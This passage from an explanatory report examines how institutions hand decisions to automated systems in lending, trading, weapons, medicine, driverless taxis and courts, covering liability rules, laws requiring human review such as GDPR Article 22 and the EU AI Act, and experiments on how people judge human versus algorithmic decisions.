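| Who sorted the loans | Share accepted | Delinquency among accepted loans |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.5% | 1.03 |
| 1995 program | 44.8% | 0.21 |
| 2000 program | 87.4% | 0.70 |

The loans that underwriters accepted went bad slightly more often than the sample as a whole, so their judgment didn't help on these loans. The 1995 program accepted fewer loans, but the loans it accepted performed far better. The 2000 version accepted many more people than the underwriters, and its borrowers still fell behind about a third less often.

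Freddie Mac staff ran this test on the company's own product, using loans from a single programme. A lender had already approved every loan, so the sample excluded obviously bad applications, which the underwriters may have been better at spotting. House prices also rose during most of the period, which helps struggling borrowers sell or refinance. Even allowing for these limitations, the gap is too large to conclude that the underwriters did well.

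The higher approval rate also made the change easier to accept politically. Senator Carol Moseley Braun had asked both companies for written assurances that automation would benefit borrowers. When Gates and colleagues ran 2002 applications through successive versions of the system, the acceptance rate for low- and moderate-income households rose from about 52% under the 1995 rules to 83% under the 2002 rules. Lenders can respond to better predictions by making more loans, but an employer with ten vacancies still has only ten after its hiring test improves, so any change in who gets the jobs means that some people who would have been hired are not.

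Automated rules did harm that a loan-by-loan test doesn't measure. Loan Prospector sometimes accepted borrowers whose debt payments took as much as 72% of their income, while manual guidelines usually stopped below 36%. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that house prices rose faster where lenders that adopted it early had a larger market share, and that prices in different counties began to move together more closely. Errors by thousands of underwriters judging risk separately partly cancel out, but underwriters who all rely on one program make the same error at the same time. Automation doesn't fully explain the housing crash, though, because Credit Slips noted in 2006 that lenders were still typically underwriting the riskiest subprime loans by hand.

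### What a score earned, and which loans nobody reviews

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) measured the profit from scoring applicants at a company that lent to car buyers with poor credit. About 35% of its loans defaulted within a year. Until June 2001 the company didn't look at applicants' credit histories and asked everyone for at least $600 down. After that, a score determined which cars each applicant could finance and the minimum down payment, which rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants.

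Profit rose by about $1,000 per loan, on loans averaging around $9,000. Roughly half the gain came from discouraging risky borrowers and half from lending more to safer ones. This was a before-and-after comparison, but the researchers checked it against changes in applicants and local economies. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (2013), also reports that profits became more similar across dealerships, which suggests that the score made up for weaker local judgment.

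A gain that large makes the company's delay hard to explain, since lenders elsewhere had used scores for forty years. Executives traced the idea to a senior colleague with a quantitative background, hired in the late 1990s, and the company then spent several years building and testing the system. Its competitors had mostly been lending in the old way too, so none of them had forced it to change.

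American lenders now decide most applications for credit cards, shop finance and small personal loans automatically. Upstart, which arranges loans for banks, told investors in 2025 that more than 90% of its loans went through with no human involvement. For mortgages, staff still verify incomes and property values even when a program determines eligibility. People still decide whether to lend millions to large companies. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), the head of a company that sells decision software to banks and insurers describes how these firms are extending automation with AI agents. They start with a narrow set of straightforward cases, send unusual ones to a person, and automate more cases as the agent proves accurate. A 2023 court ruling on credit scores restricts some automated lending decisions in the European Union.

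### Trading, with limits added afterwards

In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange handled 79% of the trading in the shares it listed, and a small order took ten seconds on average to fill. Much of that trading went through specialists, people on the exchange floor who each ran the market in particular shares. By October 2009 the exchange handled 25% of the trading and filled a small order in 0.7 seconds on average, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The ratio of its rivals' trading in those shares to its own had grown by about two-thirds a year.

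Regulation had been holding back this pressure, which is the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe. Electronic markets had to respect prices quoted on the floor, even when traders there were slow to honour them. A rule the SEC adopted in 2005 required electronic markets to respect only quotes that a computer could fill at once. The specialists lost their protection and then most of their work. By 2010, the SEC estimated that high-frequency firms, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, accounted for half or more of all share trading.

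On 6 May 2010, a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If other programs then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000 a minute, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had appeared. Official investigators found a very similar pattern. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

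An automatic safeguard in Chicago stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. But shares kept falling, and the Dow Jones index reached its low about two minutes later, nearly 1,000 points down on the day. Some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Regulators responded with more automatic limits. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. A later system prevents trades outside a moving price band. The SEC also required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. These limits can cause problems too. On one day in August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses made some funds harder to price. But regulators never seriously tried to have a person approve each order, since a market with that rule would lose its business to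 a competitor.

Traders had a strong reason to control their programs anyway, because errors could quickly lose them a lot of money. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital bought and sold shares for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $440 million. Knight needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the following year. Lenders take months to discover a mistake that serious, and parole boards may never discover one.

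### Weapons

An anti-ship missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away at twice the speed of sound arrives in about 37 seconds. Since 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect, track and fire at such a missile without an order once the crew has switched it to automatic. The risk of a mistake is serious. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, and a Pentagon review found that the crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system. Armed forces still accept automatic defence because waiting for a person to decide could mean losing the ship.

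The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before deployment. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from that review.

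There is little evidence that machines have chosen human targets in war. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a data link, had been used against retreating forces in Libya the year before. The panel didn't establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link, so both sides use drones whose software steers the last stretch to a target picked by an operator. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that this software raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, which would mean using one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. She found that people were still choosing the targets.

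Human approval can be cursory here too. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant in Gaza. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined each target. If the report is right, the officers had little more real authority than Cigna's doctors did, although their decisions had far higher stakes.

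In 2026 Anthropic, a supplier, tried to set the limit itself. It was willing to let the military use its AI model, Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the Pentagon insisted on every lawful use, and a $200 million contract collapsed. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August Rita Lin, the judge in the Workday case, found that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

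Anthropic also had a narrower case before the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court, presumably in that case, upheld the company's blacklisting from military contracts. The dispute was about who may set limits, and it isn't evidence that the Pentagon was about to let Claude choose targets. Even a complete victory in court would have protected only Anthropic's right to refuse. If another supplier accepts the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's refusal changes little except who sells the software.

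### The conditions for a quick handover

Five conditions recur where machines took over decisions fastest: losses show quickly, they fall on whoever decides, a single error does little damage, no profession reserves the decision for its members, and a competitor that automates gains an immediate advantage. The table applies these conditions to lending, trading, weapons and hiring.

| Condition | Small loans | Executing trades | Stopping missiles | Choosing people to attack | Hiring |
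|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | For some jobs |
| Quick losses that fall on the decider | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Cheap errors | Yes | Usually | No | No | No |
| No profession in the way | Yes | After 2005 | No | No | No licence, but managers resist |
| Rivals gain at once | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Five conditions can easily be made to fit a handful of cases after the fact. Comparing types of loan is a better test, because the same banks often make several types under much the same competition. Most of the largest lenders were scoring applicants for cards and other consumer loans by the end of the 1970s. Most large banks began scoring small businesses only in the mid-1990s, because the firms and their paperwork varied so much, and small banks often used the scores only as advice. Automation had reached more than half of mortgages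 by 2000, while loans to large companies still depend on people. Lenders automated small, uniform loans first and have never automated large, unusual ones, as the first and third conditions predict.

Missile defence is an exception to the pattern, because the machine fires even though errors can kill and officers are in charge. Automation there depends on how much harm an error would do compared with waiting for a person. The same comparison explains the defibrillator, and why the pressure to act quickly hasn't led governments to automate nuclear launch. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

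In hiring, firms had rivals, but most of the other conditions were weak. A bad hire takes months to show, and the firm bears the loss while the manager still decides whom to hire. In the earlier example, a better test might save an employer 2.5% of its wage bill, whereas scoring was worth about 11% of the amount lent at the car-finance company. Even that company waited until 2001 to adopt scoring, so a large gain isn't enough to bring about a handover if no rival is taking it.

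Employers automated rejections, and Louisiana automated access to parole hearings. In both cases, a wrongful refusal harms the person refused. Institutions readily hand over a decision when its errors do them little harm, either because the errors are small or because they harm someone else. Quick losses to the institution making the decision encourage checks and corrections. Knight's losses led its competitors to check their software, and lenders' own losses give them a reason to correct a bad score.

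## Liability and laws that require a human decision

Lenders could let formulas decide small loans partly because they bore the losses from bad loans themselves. In medicine and many other fields, the person harmed has to go to court to make anyone else pay, so liability rules affect who is willing to let a machine decide. Liability can push doctors to follow a machine, and driverless taxi companies won the right to operate partly by accepting it, although forecasters usually expect liability to slow the adoption of AI.

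### What a doctor risks by following unusual advice

An American patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor caused harm and fell short of what a reasonable doctor would have done. Courts have traditionally judged this by what other doctors normally do, so customary treatment is a good defence even when it goes badly.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a program recommends an unusual drug dose that seriously harms 3% of patients, while the standard dose seriously harms 4%. A successful claim costs the doctor the equivalent of $500,000 in money, time and reputation. A harmed patient wins 10% of the time if the doctor gave the standard dose and 40% if the doctor gave the unusual one.

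| Customary treatment | Doctor's choice | Patients harmed | Harmed patients who win | Expected cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 4% | 10% | $2,000 |
| Standard dose | Program's dose | 3% | 40% | $6,000 |
| Program's dose | Standard dose | 4% | 40% | $8,000 |
| Program's dose | Program's dose | 3% | 10% | $1,500 |

The program's dose is always better for patients, but until other doctors follow the program, using it triples the doctor's expected cost. She would be safer in court using it only if it harmed fewer than 1% of patients. Once other doctors follow it, she would be safer doing the same unless it harmed more than 16% of patients, four times as many as the old dose. The same liability rule can therefore delay the use of a good program and later protect the use of a harmful one.

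Liability standards can shift toward following AI without new legislation. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that doctors are safest for now if they use AI to confirm their own judgment. She expects that jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice, even when its advice departs from standard care.

### How potential jurors judge doctors

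In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether jurors would penalise unusual treatment. They gave American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high, and her doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

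*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. It also included 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge. The table gives the average ratings, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
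|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects, gives high dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose | Rejects, gives standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Refusing the high dose and keeping to standard care did not clearly help a doctor in any group, and in 2020 she did slightly worse than one who accepted it. This contradicts the first half of the invented example, in which a doctor who gave unusual treatment was four times as likely to lose in court. Following custom seems to protect a doctor less than legal scholars expected, at least when her hospital routinely uses the AI.

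Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. The later American results suggest the opposite, since the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, though differences between the samples may explain some of the drop.

Neither experiment reproduces a trial, where jurors hear experts from both sides, and most malpractice claims settle. A rating of 5 can't be converted into a probability of losing a lawsuit. The results are good evidence that malpractice law isn't a large obstacle to following AI, but weaker evidence that it pushes doctors to do so.

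The legal pressure to keep a human involved is clearer in radiology. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors. In the hypothetical case, AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered brain damage. Nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% if she had also read it beforehand. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but lowers liability. Radiologists who do so to protect themselves in court therefore lose some of the time that AI could save.

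His colleague Grayson Baird argues that radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with AI, because a patient's lawyer will use the disagreement against them if they are wrong. A radiologist can protect herself by following up every alarm, but this means extra scans and worry for patients. Agreeing with the AI that a scan is normal protects her less. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which half of the mock jurors sided with the patient even when the AI had also missed the bleed. That share fell to a third when the researchers told jurors what proportion of the scans the AI called normal were actually abnormal. Liability thus gives radiologists more reason to follow the AI's alarms than its all-clears, although most of the labour saving would come from letting AI clear normal scans on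 its own.

### Fear of personal consequences

Professionals act on what they think a court or an employer would do, which may not match the experiments. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who worked in medicine, law, journalism and public services or had studied such work closely. One medical participant pointed out that doctors pay for expensive malpractice insurance and algorithms don't, and didn't want instructions from a tool unless somebody else took over the liability. Another participant described clinicians asking whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor would have to pay.

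Concerns about liability extended beyond money. A participant from the legal profession said judges might avoid AI because a bad decision could become a "political liability" if they later ran for office. In 1958, Hayner reported similar worries among parole boards. Some AI vendors promise to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but the lawyer is still responsible to the client, and compensation can't restore a professional licence or a reputation. Several participants were happier to use AI for administrative work, where a mistake would do them little harm.

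Sixteen interviews can show which fears exist but not how many decisions those fears hold back. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Other evidence suggests that some of this fear is temporary. Radiologists in a British hospital study, *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, had the same concern before they started using a chest X-ray program, but they soon became comfortable disagreeing with it. Familiarity also made them more willing to use it.

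### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is the broadest rule against unreviewed decisions. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

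A bank that relies on an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR can refuse a loan automatically and have an employee review the decision only if the applicant complains. A bank can also try to avoid Article 22 altogether by having an employee approve the automated result, although regulators say that token approval isn't enough.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that second route harder. A German bank had refused a woman a loan, and she had asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank decided. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The EU court considered who had real authority over the decision, not who formally signed it.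 The same issue is in dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*. But the court left unclear how much weight a lender has to give a score before the rule applies.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. Developers have to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The article doesn't require those people to look at each case.

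The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this double check for policing, migration and border control if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police could then act on a match without the second confirmation, even though a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

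Some American states have narrower and stricter rules. Since January 2025, California has barred the health insurers it regulates from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must decide after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still approve care automatically. Doctors had signed Cigna's bulk denials, so the law's effect depends on whether regulators check for more than a signature.

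Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025. Only a licensed professional may provide therapy, and AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client. Professionals can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Each violation can carry a fine of up to $10,000. The law applies to services that offer therapy, but does little to stop people from discussing their depression with a general chatbot.

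Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, covering AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and important services. It would have let people appeal an adverse decision to a human reviewer where technically feasible. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What a person must do | Effect on unreviewed decisions |
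|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Decide, or reconsider on request where an exception applies | Blocks some |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Be able to monitor, override and stop the system | Blocks few apart from biometric matches |
| California, medical denials | In force | Decide each denial on medical grounds | Blocks denials but not approvals |
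| Illinois, therapy | In force | Provide the therapy | Blocks them within licensed therapy |
| Colorado | Replacement starts January 2027 | Reconsider some adverse decisions afterwards | Does not block them |

Only the California and Illinois rules reserve a whole class of decisions for a professional, and both are narrow. The European rules cover far more decisions but leave institutions more ways to automate them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a test for whether a person controls a decision or only signs it. A named person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop it and reverse it, and must have something to lose by failing to act. The paper calls for such a person for every consequential decision, but warns that "the name is decoration" if the record of a decision can change nothing. An insurance doctor with two seconds per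 claim fails the test because she can't detect a serious problem in that time.

### Rules that lawmakers delayed or relaxed

The AI Act's rules for hiring, credit and policing systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an amendment published on 24 July postponed them. National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028.

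The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives missing technical standards as one reason for delaying the Act's oversight rules. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates and that the amendment mainly gave Brussels more time. The delay gives companies and agencies 16 more months to put hiring and credit systems into use before the oversight rules apply.

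Article 22 has lasted longer, and a similar rule was already in the EU's 1995 data protection directive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft by the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change. The Council agreed its position on the wider reform on 21 October and will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The current Article 22 remains in force until they agree on a text.

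Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in 2025, about seven years after the law took effect, it relaxed the restriction on fully automated decisions. Organisations there can now fully automate most decisions that seriously affect people if they tell those people and offer human review afterwards. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

Broad rules that required a lot of preparation, such as Colorado's and the AI Act's, were the easiest to postpone because few people relied on them yet. Narrow bans have held up better so far. Doctors and therapists have good reason to defend the California and Illinois laws, which protect their work as well as their patients. But both laws are less than two years old, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

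### Who pays when the machine is wrong

From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume there was one. A system that misses an occasional tumour isn't necessarily defective, since no one can expect it to be perfect.

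The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, but not a wrongly refused loan or a lost job offer. It therefore makes developers pay for some errors by AI in medicine and vehicles, but does little about AI in hiring and lending. The European Commission also proposed a law that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

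Members of the US Congress have circulated a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft has only one Republican backer.

Making developers liable for their systems' errors could speed up or slow down the handover of decisions to AI. A hospital has less reason to keep a human reviewer if the developer pays for the errors. But a developer that can't watch how hospitals use its product may raise the price or require human review in the contract, which would let it blame the hospital if nobody had checked the output.

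Insurers face a further problem because copies of one system can all fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If every clinic uses the same AI and all the copies fail together, the insurer pays $1 billion in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. The average is $10 million a year in both cases, but a single $1 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

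Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies. W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of business policy that applies to almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription pilot, obtained a malpractice policy for its AI before the pilot began. A firm that can't get such cover has to bear the risk itself or keep an insured professional in charge.

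### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no driver to hold responsible. California requires a company that runs one to have state permits and at least $5 million in insurance or other financial cover. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In return, the car makes every driving decision without waiting for a person, although remote staff can give it guidance when it gets stuck.

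Waymo, the largest American operator, was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week by February 2026. Its safety record helps explain why it can afford the liability. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25.3 million driverless miles and found two injury claims, compared with the 26 expected from human drivers. Waymo had an interest in the result, but insurance claims are harder to present favorably than a company's own crash reports.

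By a rough calculation, a company could have afforded the liability even with an ordinary safety record. If a driver costs $20 an hour and averages 20 miles an hour, removing the driver over 25.3 million miles saves about $25 million. If each injury claim costs $100,000, a figure invented for illustration, 26 claims cost $2.6 million. A company could therefore profit from cars no safer than human drivers, or even somewhat less safe. Permits matter because liability alone isn't enough to keep such cars off the road.

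Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, could pay for its crashes too. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024.

Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and in December 2025 the company recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles. That month, a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars stranded at dark traffic lights. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Insurers fear problems like those with the buses and the power cut because every car runs much the same software, so one fault can affect many cars at once. But a single update can also correct the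 whole fleet.

Courts divide the blame differently when a person is still nominally driving. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had reached down for his phone while using the company's Autopilot system. A British law passed in 2024 avoids this split for cars that the government approves as self-driving. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and the person in the seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. The government plans to put the law fully into effect in late 2027.

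Medical AI companies could make a similar bargain if a regulator let them, and Doctronic's insurance is an early attempt. Such a bargain would be harder to make for parole, because a company can't compensate the people its software wrongly keeps in prison if nobody knows who they are.

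## Public acceptance of machine decisions

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it got their case right, because they think a person should have made it. A company that accepts liability can compensate people its machine harms, but that doesn't address this objection. In surveys, large majorities of Americans reject machine authority over consequential decisions. If they acted on that view, institutions would have to keep people in charge however accurate the machines became. So far, people have mostly tolerated machine decisions unless a system visibly harmed many of them at once, and they seem to object much less when a person signs the decision.

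### Accuracy and legitimacy

A decision is accurate if it gets the facts or the forecast right. Psychologists call it legitimate if people accept the decider's right to make it, even when they lose. A prisoner may be too dangerous to release and still reject the decision to deny him parole because nobody heard him, gave him reasons or can be held to account for it.

Procedural justice is psychologists' term for the fairness of a process, as distinct from its outcome. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler used interviews with Chicago residents to argue that people obey the law partly because they think the authorities treat them fairly. Interviews can't establish the cause, but experiments show that people value a hearing for its own sake. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students who could comment on a work target only after the experimenter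 had fixed it still thought the procedure fairer than students who couldn't comment at all. This means an institution can gain acceptance with a hearing that changes nothing.

Courts face a related problem when they oversee expert agencies whose decisions they aren't competent to judge. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes how American courts instead check the process, including whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons. Agencies must also hear from affected people before making rules. Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI that helps to govern AI, but they would suit a benefits office too. A language model can easily write reasons for a decision, but it is much harder to show that those reasons produced it.

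### The case for a right to a human decision

The philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a judge owes a defendant more than the correct sentence. She thinks someone who understands what life in prison would mean for this particular person should make the decision and tell him. Otherwise, in her view, the court fails to respect his dignity, and the officials who hand the decision to a machine diminish their own. Her argument doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes. She claims this right only for some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to decide which ones.

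This is persuasive for a life sentence, which a judge may spend days considering. It is much less persuasive for decisions that officials make by the thousand, since a Cigna doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim doesn't take on any moral weight. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that having a powerful stranger hurriedly examine your failings and rank you can be humiliating, and that the stranger may dislike you. An impersonal machine could do less harm to a person's dignity. He also doubts that human decisions are more open, because a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. He concludes that neither accuracy, participation nor the giving of reasons justifies a general right to a human decision, and proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

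Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms can't yet handle, and that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. This objection applies more strongly to a score based on seven factors than to a language model that can read a prisoner's letter, though the model may still give the letter the wrong weight. They also say that people often review algorithmic output badly, which weakens the case for the usual compromise of adding a human reviewer.

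A more practical argument for access to a person is that people can catch a system's mistakes. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. A better system might have asked Taylor about the record before rejecting her. Until agencies build systems that do this reliably, the right to reach a person is a useful safeguard, whatever one thinks about dignity.

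### Experiments with human and robot judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether Americans think a human judge is fairer than an algorithm. Each of 1,710 participants read a story in which a man was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace the reasoning through a flowchart. In the algorithm's hearings, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

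The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower on average, and the gap was not clearly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera. In a second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points, about a third of a standard deviation. The table gives the average ratings in that experiment, calculated from the published estimates.

| Procedure | Person decides | Algorithm decides |
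|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning can't be traced | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning can be traced | 4.94 | 4.32 |

A hearing and a traceable decision each made the algorithm seem fairer, but they helped the human judge at least as much, so the human still seemed fairer when both offered the same procedure. An algorithm with both features seemed about as fair as a human judge with neither. That comparison is relevant to insurers and benefits offices, where staff often decide cases without a hearing and give little explanation.

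The ratings depended more on the type of case than on whether a human or an algorithm decided it. In the first experiment, an algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence for manslaughter scored about 4.4, while a human arbitrator who refused a camera refund scored 3.6. Participants probably judged the procedure partly by whether they thought the person deserved to lose.

Chen and colleagues estimate that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explain 57% of the gap in the second experiment, while the feeling of being heard explains only 2%. If so, the gap should shrink as people see evidence that machines are accurate. But they assume that these beliefs cause the fairness ratings, and someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it lower on everything. Some participants also evidently doubted the algorithm's accuracy, even though the stories described it as highly accurate.

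In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people didn't want machines to make moral decisions in medicine, law, driving or war, even when the outcome was good. Participants seemed to object partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advice made it more acceptable. In 2025 Gray and other colleagues reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice slightly above that of a *New York Times* ethics columnist. People may therefore come to respect a machine's moral reasoning but still not want it to make the decisions.

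*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise in which a human judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, this removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the human judge barely scrutinized the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment with 264 people, also found that full automation reduces perceived fairness and suggests that adding a person preserves trust.

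If these results hold outside experiments, public opinion will make it harder to remove human reviewers but do little to stop them from being overloaded. Nevada's plan for disputed unemployment claims shows how this could happen. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) reports that AI would draft a ruling from the hearing transcript and documents, and a human referee would sign it if she agreed. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Signing would be easier than disagreeing, because a referee who disagreed would have to revise the draft and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The claimant would still get a hearing, written reasons and a person's signature.

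### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

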